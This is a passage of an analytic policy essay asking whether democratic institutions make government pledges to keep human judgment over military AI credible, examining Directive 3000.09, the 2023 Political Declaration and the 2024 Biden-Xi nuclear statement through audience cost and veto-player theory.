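# Do Democratic Institutions Make Promises of Military AI Restraint More Credible?

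## What a promise of human judgment commits a military to

Several governments have publicly promised that people, not artificial intelligence (AI) systems, will make specified military decisions. These human-judgment pledges matter to citizens and soldiers at home, who want someone to answer for the use of force, and to rivals abroad who fear that an opponent's machines might attack by mistake or fight too fast for anyone to stop them. Many political scientists argue that rivals can believe democracies more readily than autocracies, because a legislature, courts, a free press and whistleblowers can expose or punish a government that breaks its word. That argument is harder to sustain for promises about software inside secret military systems.

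When a state announces that its commanders will keep the decision to use force, a rival's defense ministry has to decide how much to change its own plans. It must judge how many minutes officers can take to confirm a warning before they respond, and whether to automate part of its own air defense in case the other side has already done so. It must also judge whether a missile that lands without explanation was fired on someone's order. If the promise is sound, there is probably a person on the other side who can explain the strike and stop the next one, but the strike also looks more deliberate. If the promise is hollow, the ministry has to guess whether the strike was an order or a malfunction.

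A pledge of this kind is an assurance, a promise not to do something a rival fears. A rival can see a state carry out a threat, but it has to infer that a state is keeping an assurance because there is no action to see. Analysts therefore look for a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because breaking it would be hard, damaging or against the promiser's interest.

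A promise is better evidence of a state's intentions when states expect to suffer for breaking it, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the analyst starts with a 50 percent estimate that the other state will keep humans in charge. If nine in ten states that mean to keep such a promise would make it, and nine in ten that mean to break it would too, hearing the promise leaves the estimate at 50 percent. Now suppose exposure is so likely and painful that only three in ten of the would-be breakers would make the promise. Hearing it then raises the estimate to 75 percent (0.45 divided by the sum of 0.45 and 0.15).

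### The three main pledges

The oldest of these promises is Directive 3000.09, an internal rule of the US military. The Department of Defense issued it in November 2012 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and replaced it in January 2023 with a revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The central sentence is nearly identical in both. The department must design weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

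That sentence requires the weapon to be designed to leave room for judgment, but it sets no minimum for how much judgment anyone then exercises. The 2023 glossary has entries for "fielding", "operator" and "target selection" but none for human judgment or its appropriate level. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticized the department for missing a chance to clear up the ambiguity of the 2012 text. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, also noted that the revision still left the phrase unexplained.

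The directive does not ban weapons that pick their own targets. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out a process for approving such systems. Three senior officials must agree before formal development and three before fielding, and they must verify, among other things, that the system allows appropriate human judgment. That judgment can come early, when a commander decides to switch a weapon on in a given area for a given time, after which the machine chooses what to hit. Someone who hears "humans will decide" may imagine a person approving each shot, but the Pentagon has not promised that.

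Some weapons do not need this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming materiel such as missiles. The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed platforms, mines, or any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion matters most to a rival worried about escalation, because a program that estimates whether an enemy is about to attack, drafts a campaign plan, or advises a general on how to answer a strike may shape a war more than any single drone. The directive covers such a program only if it is part of a weapon system. The directive also applies only to the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, pointed out that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in American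 drone strikes.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not mention the sentence on human judgment, so on a plain reading the design duty still applies. But the senior review is where officials outside the service that wants the weapon verify that it meets that duty. Waiving the review removes much of the assurance that the duty has been met, and the directive itself does not require the military to tell the public about the waiver.

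The second pledge is an international declaration on military AI, which the US State Department published on February 16, 2023, at a summit in The Hague. On November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed a revised version. By March 2024 the number had reached 54, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The final version's ten measures omit the strongest clauses on human command from the February text. One would have had states keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The other repeated the Pentagon's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, according to Inside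 Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks 2023) presents the declaration's final text with a commentary by two US defense officials, one of whom helped to develop it. They explain that the declaration covers decision-support tools as well as weapons, and even payroll software, which closes the directive's largest gap in scope. But its obligations are weak. The declaration has no legal force. States should train the people who use military AI well enough to make "context-informed judgments", and senior officials should oversee high-consequence systems, but no measure requires a human decision before force is used. The clause on auditing matters especially to the rival's analyst. It says that military AI should be open to audit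 by a state's own "relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks add that it does not require a state to let outsiders understand or audit anything. Endorsing states also undertake to release "appropriate" information about how they carry out the measures, so each can choose what a rival learns. Some governments later declined to sign even the non-binding declaration of the 2026 summit on the same subject.

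The third pledge is a single sentence. When President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, both endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point.

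The Lima sentence is narrower than the abandoned clause of February 2023. The earlier wording also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision, and so the warning systems and advice a president would rely on. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. A leader who personally orders a nuclear strike ten minutes after an AI system falsely reports an incoming attack has kept the promise. The sentence also leaves out conventional forces and provides no means of checking compliance. It is valuable for comparing regimes because a democracy and an autocracy made the same promise on the same day. If domestic institutions make promises more credible, Beijing had better grounds to trust the American promise than Washington had to trust the Chinese one.

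### Why outsiders cannot see compliance

The other side can check a treaty limit on missile silos by photographing them. Photographs are much less useful for checking a limit on autonomy, which often depends on how a crew has set a weapon. The 2023 directive refers to "weapon systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". In semi-autonomous mode, the weapon strikes only targets an operator has selected, while in autonomous mode it selects targets itself. The launcher, airframe and warhead can be the same in both, so a satellite image of the weapon doesn't show which mode its crew will use.

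Access to the software would give foreign inspectors only limited help. The directive requires reviewers to confirm, before a new autonomous weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, so an inspector's knowledge of the code could be out of date within days. The directive also requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity to keep out unauthorized parties, which by default include foreign inspectors. These are inferences from the directive's terms, not findings from a trial inspection. A verification scheme that both sides designed together might work better, but none of the three pledges contains one.

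Even if a rival knew the system's settings perfectly, it would still face the harder problem of knowing whether the operator exercises judgment. People who work with automated systems tend to trust them too much, accepting a recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias, and Steene and Jenks describe people affected by it as concurring with the machine "reflexively or thoughtlessly". If an officer receives eighty targeting recommendations in a shift and approves them all, the log shows eighty human decisions, whether the system was very good and the officer checked each case with care or the officer stopped reading after the tenth. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how long each decision took, what else the screen displayed, and whether the officer caught errors that a supervisor had planted as a test. If anyone keeps such records,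 it is the military, and the rival sees only the strikes.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Washington's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that putting a human in the loop creates a "false sense of security" and can make accidents more likely by giving people under stress more work. Her argument complicates any call for stricter wording. She gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots are told by the Navy to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and manual corrections cause crashes. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft during the launch. Kahn says American officials deliberately chose the phrase about appropriate levels of judgment so that it could cover the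 whole range of systems without excusing anyone from responsibility.

This is a real defense of the wording, but it also shows why the promise is hard to verify. A rule requiring a person to press a button for each target would be easier to check, but an inattentive operator could satisfy it, and in fast defensive combat it might get people killed. The flexible standard comes closer to requiring what matters, that someone capable of judging actually did so, but outsiders cannot measure that. A rival can therefore verify no more when a government adopts the standard in good faith than when it adopts it for cover.

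Insiders may not have a much better view. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, published a survey of ten officials who were building ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The principles, which the department circulated in a 2021 memo, are also separate from Directive 3000.09, so the survey does not show that anybody broke the human-judgment rule. But if the people building a system do not know whether anyone will monitor it, a legislator,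 a reporter or a foreign intelligence service will find it even harder to learn that its operators have stopped exercising judgment.

### Hidden breach and open revision

A government can depart from its pledge through a hidden breach or an open revision. In a hidden breach, it secretly breaks the pledge while still professing it. For example, a unit might run its drones in autonomous mode without the required approval while the ministry continues to cite the rule at conferences. In an open revision, the government changes or drops the pledge by a lawful, announced decision. Either way, a rival may end up facing machines that choose their own targets, but an open revision gives it notice and time to adjust.

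The Pentagon's rewriting of Directive 3000.09 in 2023 is a clear case of open revision. Officials announced the change, published the new text, and described it as "a clarification, not a major change", in the words of one official whom DoD ManTech, a Defense Department website, quotes without a name. Anyone can lay the two versions side by side and see what moved:

- The 2012 text listed what its testing and training measures would "ensure", such as that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. In 2023 the same measures "will provide sufficient confidence" of it.
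- Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost its communications link could not go on to attack targets that no authorized operator had selected. The 2023 text has no such sentence, though a weapon intended to select for itself in any mode still counts as autonomous.
- The 2012 waiver could not remove the legal review of a new weapon. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still obliges the military services to carry out legal reviews.
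- Supervised autonomous systems that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against materiel targets joined the list of weapons that need no senior review.

None of these changes is dramatic, but most of them give the military more room. The text also gained requirements, including consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI. A rival could have read all of it on the day of publication. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days, according to a letter of protest from Senator Ruben Gallego (2026). Rivals will be able to read that version too if the department publishes it.

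Some departures are neither clearly breaches nor clearly revisions. A waiver is lawful, so it does not breach the directive, but a rival learns no more from an undisclosed waiver than from a hidden breach. Vague wording also matters, because the vaguer a pledge is, the more a government can change its practice without breaking or revising the pledge. If "appropriate" human judgment meant ten minutes of a colonel's attention one year and two seconds of a sergeant's the next, the text would not have changed and nobody would have clearly violated it.

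### Four tests of credibility

The distinction yields four tests for any human-judgment pledge, from a democracy or from anyone else.

1. *Would anyone notice a breach?* The settings and habits that decide compliance sit inside classified systems, and all three pledges leave outsiders without a right to look.
2. *Would anyone punish it?* Punishment could mean a lost election, a dismissed minister, a court order or a cut in funds. If exposure costs the government nothing, it adds nothing to the promise.
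3. *How hard is the pledge to change openly?* A Deputy Secretary of Defense, Ashton Carter, signed the 2012 directive, and another, Kathleen Hicks, approved its replacement. The Lima sentence has no treaty behind it at all, and a later president could simply stop repeating it.
4. *Does the rival know and believe all this?* The three texts are public, so the words reach Beijing or Moscow easily. Belief is another matter, since the analyst there also reads of plans such as the new US command for autonomous warfare described in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

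A good result on one test does not make up for a failure on another. Severe punishment deters little if a breach is almost certain to stay secret, and a rule that only a statute can change reassures no one if the military can break it unseen. Even if a country does well on the first three tests, its rival will not change its plans if the rival's analysts think the country's parliament and newspapers are just for show.

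The case for democratic promises relies on four institutions to help meet these tests. The legislature should mainly help with the third, by writing the rule into law so that a defense minister cannot drop it with a signature. It can also punish breaches through hearings and budgets, and demand reports that make them easier to notice. Courts should help with the second by giving unlawful acts consequences that the government does not control, provided that the rule is law and somebody can bring a case. The press should help with the first, and also with the fourth, because the rival's officials can read about both breaches and revisions. Whistleblowers also help with the first, and they may matter most for this promise, since a person in the operations room is among the few who could know that the approvals had become automatic.

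## Theory: domestic punishment for broken promises

The belief that democracies make more credible promises draws heavily on a theory about threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled an international crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders, each of whom can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers audience costs, the political penalty for publicly breaking their word, and in the model these costs grow as the public confrontation goes on.

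Suppose a president announces that she will fight if a neighbor's troops cross a river. If she then lets them cross, she loses the land beyond it, as she would have without the speech, and also looks like a leader whose word can't be trusted. If she moves troops to the border and repeats the demand on television, retreat becomes more humiliating, and at some point it may be worse for her than war. The neighbor can conclude that she probably cares about the river, since a president who cared little would probably not have risked that humiliation. It can also conclude that she may no longer be able to retreat, however she felt at the start.

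In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, while visible differences in military strength have no direct effect once the crisis has begun. Fearon suggested that democracies usually have the stronger audience. As Weeks (2008) explains in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, the reasoning is that a democratic leader cannot control whether voters punish a retreat, whereas scholars assume that a dictator has more control over his own survival in office. Democracies should therefore signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies. Fearon thought this might ease the security dilemma between democracies, in which each state arms because it cannot tell whether the other's weapons are meant for attack.

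The model itself doesn't imply that democracies have stronger audiences. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that Fearon called this link a "plausible working hypothesis". The model also assumes that audiences punish a leader who backs down, and theorists have struggled to explain why self-interested people would do so. The usual explanations are that a failed bluff damages the country's reputation or exposes the leader as incompetent. Slantchev adds that the argument may depend on further premises, for example that leaders have no other way to coerce an opponent and that a public threat doesn't make it harder for the opponent to give in.

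### From threats to restraint

A leader breaks a threat by publicly failing to act, but breaks a promise of restraint by acting, often in secret. The president in the example may well be able to hide that her air-defense network now chooses its own targets, though she cannot hide that she let the neighbor's army cross the river.

Voters also have less reason to be angry about a broken promise of restraint than about an abandoned threat. They feel humiliated when a leader backs down from a threat because it usually means giving something up to a foreign rival. Breaking the promise usually gives their country an edge over the rival, and some voters may think it shrewd. In the crises Fearon describes, each public step increases the punishment a leader would face for retreating. But governments tend to make human-judgment pledges in quiet years, and no confrontation follows to make voters remember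 them.

Weeks believes that leaders can also be punished at home for breaking a promise of peace, such as a pledge not to attack a neighboring country. But an invasion is as public as backing down from a threat, so her example doesn't show what happens when nobody sees the breach. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, study only threats and note that audience-cost theorists generally treat promises differently.

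### Exposure multiplied by punishment

The threat of domestic punishment deters a leader from secretly breaking a promise only if exposure is likely enough. In an example with invented figures, a government has promised to keep humans in charge but could gain a military advantage worth 10 by secretly delegating some decisions to AI. If the secret comes out, the leader suffers a punishment worth 20. The expected punishment is 20 times the chance of exposure, so the pledge holds only if that chance exceeds one half.

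Suppose a leader gains 10 by breaking a promise and loses 20 if caught. In a democracy with a free press and an inquisitive legislature, the chance of being caught might be 0.6. The expected punishment is then 12, so the leader does better to keep the promise. In an autocracy where the chance is 0.1, the expected punishment is only 2, so the leader does better to cheat. Since the gain and the punishment are the same in both countries, a rival has more reason to believe the democracy only because its secrets are harder to keep.

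Suppose the gain rises to 50, perhaps because superhuman AI could run a campaign faster than any human staff could follow. To deter the leader, the probability of exposure would have to exceed 2.5, which is impossible. Even a leader who was certain to be caught would have a net gain of 30.

| | Chance of exposure | Expected punishment | Net result of cheating, gain of 10 | Net result of cheating, gain of 50 |
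|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.6 | 12 | −2: keeps the pledge | +38: breaks it |
| Autocracy | 0.1 | 2 | +8: breaks it | +48: breaks it |

The democracy's advantage in the first case is small. If the punishment fell from 20 to 16, its leader would expect to lose only 9.6 and would cheat. The leader would also cheat if tighter classification rules cut the chance of exposure to 0.4.

The example also assumes that the government keeps its gain after exposure. If exposure instead forced it to close the program before it gained anything, the leader would profit only if the program stayed secret. The pledge would then hold if the chance of exposure exceeded the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the punishment. That threshold is one third for a gain of 10 and about 0.71 for a gain of 50. A very open state could keep its word even with a gain of 50, although the democracy with a 0.6 chance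 of exposure still would not. A promise is therefore more credible when the legislature can shut down a secret program it discovers than when it can only embarrass a minister.

Another assumption is that everyone recognizes a breach once a reporter reveals it. The American directive's standard of "appropriate" judgment makes that doubtful. If a newspaper reported that a unit had left a weapon to choose targets for a week, the Pentagon could reply that the commander who switched it on exercised the appropriate level of judgment. If there is an even chance that the public would accept this reply and let the matter drop, the democracy's expected punishment falls from 12 to 6, and its leader cheats. The pledge holds only if the chance that the public rejects the excuse is greater than five in six.

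### When the gain is enormous

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a case in which the temptation to break a promise would be very large. They suppose that the United States might acquire AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else does. Some analysts think this could bring a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every domain of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not convinced that such an advantage is possible, but an adversary that feared it might go to war to prevent it. They therefore ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use the advantage to threaten other nations' survival.

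A promise not to threaten a rival's survival differs from a human-judgment pledge. A state could threaten no one's survival and still run a fully automated army, or it could destroy a rival with a person approving every strike. Under either promise, though, a state agrees not to use a capability that its rival fears and cannot easily inspect.

In their model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses how large a penalty to attach to breaking its promise, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war in which each side would lose *c*. If B holds back, A obtains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive A gains *V* by exploiting it but incurs the penalty *m*, so it keeps its word only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. The model has no term for secrecy, and a state whose survival was under attack would almost certainly notice.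 If a government can hide a breach, however, the expected penalty is *m* times the chance of exposure, which makes the condition harder to meet.

The model also gives reason to doubt that a promise reveals whether a state means to keep it. An aggressive A makes the same promise as a restrained one, because the promise averts a war and A can decide later whether to keep it. B therefore learns nothing about A's intentions from the promise, and can be reassured only if the penalty is large enough to hold back even an aggressive state. The earlier illustration, in which a pledge raised an analyst's estimate from 50 to 75 percent, assumed that most would-be breakers stayed silent for fear of exposure. If they would sign anyway, the estimate stays at 50, and only the penalty can reassure the analyst. Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive state would reveal itself if it preferred an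 early war to leaving its advantage unused while others caught up, and if the penalty exceeded the gain by at least the cost of that war.

A penalty has to work in a future where the promiser is far stronger, which they call the power-shift problem. A loss of trade or reputation that looks heavy now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. In the worked example, this is the step from 10 to 50. The punishment may also shrink, because states hold each other to account through future dealings that a dominant state may no longer need.

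The type-shift problem is that the promiser's intentions may change. New people may take office, or the same people may become more aggressive as they get close to dominance. In the model, B refrains from war only if the chance of such a change is at most *c*/*L*, where *c* is B's loss from war and *L* is its loss if A exploits it. If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from exploitation, it can tolerate a 20 percent chance. If the risk of a lasting change is 3 percent each year, the cumulative chance passes 20 percent in the eighth year.

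Elections are the main way voters punish a leader who breaks a promise, but they can also make democratic promises less credible by bringing in successors who never made them. A new president who drops a predecessor's pledge may face very little punishment. A rival that trusts the current administration must still consider whether the next one will keep the pledge, and a human-judgment pledge has to outlast many administrations to be worth planning around. The rival can also take a less drastic step than war by automating some of its own defenses. If automating means a loss of 5 and being too slow in a crisis means a loss of 100, a 5 percent chance of bad faith is enough to justify automating.

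Patell and Guest also question whether Americans would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States appeared to benefit. They accept that a country that destroys its reputation loses something valuable, but they think this loss is probably too small to make a promise credible by itself. Their doubt is reasonable on its face, though researchers have tested voters' reactions to broken promises in survey experiments.

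It applies less fully to human-judgment pledges, which governments also make to their own citizens and soldiers. If an unsupervised weapon killed the country's own troops, voters would have a grievance unrelated to Beijing or Moscow. But they would be punishing the deaths, and they would have no such reason to punish a breach in which the weapon worked as intended. A rival fears that kind of breach at least as much as one that goes wrong.

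Spending money on restraint does not solve the problem either. Patell and Guest show that in their model a sunk cost, which a state pays whatever it does later, cannot separate restrained states from aggressive ones, because the aggressive state has more to gain from being believed and will pay just as readily. By the same reasoning, a ministry that spends heavily on ethics offices and operator training tells a rival little about what it will do in a war. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that a state recovers only by keeping its word, for example by placing assets with a third party that would forfeit them after a breach. But those assets would have to be worth as much as the state would gain from the breach. The most ambitious option is to make the forbidden act technically impossible, but outsiders would find this very hard to confirm. Patell and Guest also propose measures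 for Congress that would raise the domestic penalty for a breach.

Political penalties are more likely to make a pledge credible when the rival is uncertain. A rival that doubts the advantage is possible, or doubts that the United States would abuse it, may need only modest reassurance to refrain from war. Many human-judgment pledges are probably among the easier ones to make credible. For example, a drone that can pick out tanks faster than its operator offers only a limited gain, which ordinary political penalties might outweigh. Penalties are least likely to outweigh the gain where machine speed could decide a whole campaign, which is also where a rival would most want the pledge to hold.

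### Autocrats who answer to elites

In the worked example, the autocrat cheats because exposure is unlikely. Weeks looks instead at the punishment, which she thinks scholars have underestimated for most autocrats. These leaders depend on a party, an officer corps or a royal family whose members can remove them. For that threat to make a leader's word credible, the insiders must be able to coordinate against him, they must disapprove of his backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that he could fall.

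Plotters struggle to coordinate because each wants to join only if enough others will. A leader who controls the secret police and hands out the top jobs can keep them from finding each other, as Saddam Hussein did. Nikita Khrushchev did not personally control the KGB, so the officials who removed him from the Soviet leadership in 1964 were able to secure its cooperation first, and nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards. Weeks therefore expects one-party states, military juntas and family-run monarchies to generate audience costs much as democracies do. She expects personal dictatorships to fail to generate them. She expects the same of new democracies, because outsiders cannot yet tell whether their rules will hold. Her statistical evidence comes from military threats.

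With a 0.1 chance of exposure and a gain of 10, an autocrat keeps his promise if the punishment is greater than 100. That is more than five times what the democratic leader risks, but a deposed dictator may lose his freedom or his life. The chance of exposure may also be higher than 0.1. Weeks notes that even without a free press, a leader would find it hard to hide a retreat from regime insiders. Members of a ruling council may likewise know about a secret AI program when voters in a democracy would not.

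Insiders who knew about the breach would not necessarily object to it. In Weeks's account, insiders punish a leader because his failed bluff has hurt the country's credibility or shown him to be incompetent. A breach that foreigners never discover does neither, and the insiders may have approved it themselves. She acknowledges that scholars understand little about what such elites want. A ruling party might forbid its generals to delegate decisions to machines because it fears losing control of the army, but then self-interest would keep humans in charge and the promise would add little.

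A phrase like "appropriate levels" hampers these insiders less than it hampers voters, since a small group can privately agree on what it means, but that does not help the rival. For threats, Weeks requires only that foreigners know the leader can lose his job, a condition she calls "quite undemanding". For a human-judgment pledge, the rival would also have to know how the insiders read the phrase, whether they would learn that a unit had fallen short of it, and whether they would care.

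### Leaders who avoid clear commitments

Other critics doubt that audience costs matter much even in democracies. Snyder and Borghard searched the crises since 1945 for leaders whom voters punished for empty threats and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders seldom make threats so clear that they cannot back down. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had earlier studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders preferred vague wording, such as the Eisenhower administration's promise to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". When they did commit themselves, they could plead changed circumstances. The Reagan administration backed away from a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending it MiG fighters.

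The directive's central phrase is as loose as Snyder and Borghard would expect. Kahn may well be right that officials chose it for its flexibility, but either way it gives voters no definite standard to hold a minister to. The minister may not even need to plead changed circumstances, because "appropriate" already allows for them.

Snyder and Borghard also argue that publics care more about what a policy achieves than whether the leader is consistent. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. With military AI, it seems no more likely that a public that wanted every advantage would punish a leader for taking one he had promised to forgo. Voters who dislike autonomous weapons might well punish a government for using them, but they would do so with or without a pledge. In either case, the promise adds little to a rival's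 confidence in the government's restraint.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in a 2012 article. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he examined great-power crises that ended without war and in which at least one of the powers was a democracy. In Slantchev's summary of the argument, democratic leaders prefer vague threats and private dealings because they do not want public opinion to bind them, and their opponents ignore public commitments anyway. Trachtenberg argues that audience costs work only if the adversary understands that democratic leaders would find it hard to back down.

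For domestic punishment to make an American promise of restraint credible, an analyst in Beijing would have to believe that a defense secretary fears hearings, headlines and lost elections enough to leave a useful program unbuilt. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian governments reason this way. They cite psychological research showing that people overestimate how unified their opponents are and attribute an opponent's conduct to character when it reflects outside pressure. An analyst with these biases would read each new drone program as evidence of what Americans want and give little thought to the committees that might restrain them.

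Slantchev replies that Trachtenberg's two claims conflict, because leaders would have no need to avoid public commitments that did not bind them, and opponents would be foolish to ignore commitments that did. He finds stronger evidence that leaders avoid such commitments than that opponents ignore them, and draws on Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and his government suffered heavy political damage when it settled. In 1898, during a confrontation with France over Fashoda on the Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, went public and could then hardly make even minor concessions. Snyder and Borghard argue instead that the British public was already furious and demanding strong action over Fashoda, so its views on policy explain Salisbury's stance without audience costs.

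Scholars disagree much less about secrecy. Slantchev has "no serious quarrel" with the view that audience costs matter little when leaders can act in secret or shape public opinion, but he objects that they often cannot. His examples are public crises, however, and a weapon's operating mode is much easier to conceal than a dispute with another country.

His reply still bears on how to read the wording of the pledges. If clear commitments bound nobody, governments would have little political reason to avoid them. The removal of the clauses on human control from the 2023 declaration is consistent with governments expecting clear wording to be held against them later, although a wish for military flexibility would also explain it. Audience cost theory implies that the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is the strongest of the three pledges, because a leader who handed the launch decision to a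 machine could not call that "human control", and exposure would be damaging. But the sentence covers only the final decision, so a government could automate every earlier step without breaking a promise for which voters could punish it.

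## Theory: openness, vetoes and official secrecy

Democratic institutions might make promises more believable even if voters would never punish a broken one. Public parliamentary debates can help a rival notice a breach, and a government that needs other people's consent to change course cannot openly drop a pledge overnight. Political scientists developed these arguments mostly for aid, alliances and military threats, which governments conduct largely in public. The arguments are harder to apply to military software because governments classify so much of it.

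### What a rival learns from an open legislature

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures, and particularly the openness of their proceedings, make a country's international commitments more credible. Domestic argument can still look like a weakness in diplomacy, because a president's critics air their doubts publicly, while a dictator can bluff with confidence and decide without consulting anyone.

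Democratic legislatures nearly always have a part in putting agreements into effect, and Martin looks for their influence at that stage rather than in the bargaining, as Alm and Burkhart explain in their review of *Democratic Commitments*. If legislators have taken an organized part from early on, other states can be more confident that they will carry out the agreement. Martin found that American attempts to use food aid in ways that required long-term commitments did not succeed without support from Congress. She also used Denmark to argue that European countries whose parliaments join negotiations early carry out much more of what they agree to.

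At this stage, a promise of restraint works differently from a promise of food aid. Food aid stops unless Congress pays for it, so the recipient can watch the vote, but keeping humans in charge of weapons requires no such vote. Breaking the pledge may require money, which gives legislators some power over a large new program, such as a fleet of weapons built to choose their own targets. They have much less power over a unit that switches on an autonomous mode in equipment the military has already bought.

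A rival state may learn more from opposition parties than from formal votes. Kenneth Schultz studied these parties as sources of information in international crises, notably in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001). An opposition party wants to win office, so it has reason to attack a threat that voters would not support or that the government seems unlikely to carry out. If it backs the threat, the adversary hears the same message from two parties that would each like to discredit the other. If it objects, the adversary learns that the threat may be a bluff. A government that expects objections should therefore bluff less often.

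By the same reasoning, a rival can judge how long a human-judgment pledge is likely to last. If both main parties endorse it, it will probably survive the next election. If the challenger campaigns on ending it, the rival has months of warning, which an autocracy would rarely give. But an opposition leader can vouch only for what she knows, and she probably doesn't know whether crews in a classified operations room still weigh the machine's recommendations. She might also hesitate to expose a breach that voters would see as an advantage over an enemy.

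In *War and Democratic Constraint*, Matthew Baum and Philip Potter argue that publics can constrain leaders only where there is a diverse, effective opposition and strong, accessible media, according to a roundtable on the book from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. Not every democracy meets both conditions, so an analyst in Beijing or Moscow would need to check them before treating a government's promises as more credible because it is elected.

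Charles Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003) combined several of these ideas to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. It argued that democracies can make lasting agreements because they are open to outside scrutiny, their governments change in an orderly way, their leaders answer to voters, and their constitutions allow them to bind themselves. The argument is strongest for two democracies, since each can rely on the other's institutions. In the rivalries that human-judgment pledges are meant to calm, usually only one side has these features. The autocracy may have good reason to believe the democracy's promise, but the democracy has less reason to keep it if it thinks the autocracy is cheating.

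### Why a statute binds more than a directive

A veto player is a person or body whose consent a government needs in order to change a policy. George Tsebelis, who developed the idea, argued that policies become harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. By this measure, Directive 3000.09 is a weak constraint, because the Defense Department can rewrite it without the consent of anyone outside the executive branch. Repealing a statute takes a majority in each chamber of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

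A directive still adds some credibility. Posner and Vermeule (2006) point out in *The Credible Executive* that an executive order legally binds the president who issued it until he validly repeals it, and that courts may enforce it in the meantime. They compare a president who announces an order to a dieter who tells his friends he has given up dessert. The dieter can still eat it, but he will be embarrassed. It is less clear how much the fear of embarrassment protects an internal military rule, since few voters know that Directive 3000.09 exists.

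Invented figures illustrate how much a law might add. Suppose each new presidential term brings a 30 percent chance of a president who wants to drop the pledge. A directive would then have a 34 percent chance of surviving three terms (0.7 cubed). If the pledge were a statute, and each chamber of Congress independently had an even chance of agreeing with such a president, the chance of repeal would fall to 7.5 percent a term and the chance of surviving three terms would rise to 79 percent.

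The chambers do not decide independently, however. If the president's party controlled both and always voted with him, the statute would be no harder to undo than the directive. The same problem arises in a parliamentary democracy where one party holds a firm majority, since its leaders can repeal a law they dislike. A rival therefore has to consider both the pledge's legal form and who would resist a change.

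Veto players who would make a statute requiring human judgment hard to repeal also make it hard to pass, and they do not make promises more credible for a government that has never passed such a statute. A statute does not make a hidden breach easier to detect, although anyone who detected one could accuse the government of breaking the law.

Elections work against this stability by bringing in leaders who never made the promise. An autocrat who has ruled for twenty years can break his promise whenever he likes, but the rival is at least still dealing with the person who made it. How often new leaders abandon their predecessors' commitments is a statistical question. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) suggest in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* that congressional committees take advantage of a friendly new administration to revisit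 policies made under a past president of the other party. That could help a rival discover what the last administration hid, but it could also lead the new one to discard a pledge that its predecessor had kept.

### How much legislators and judges can see

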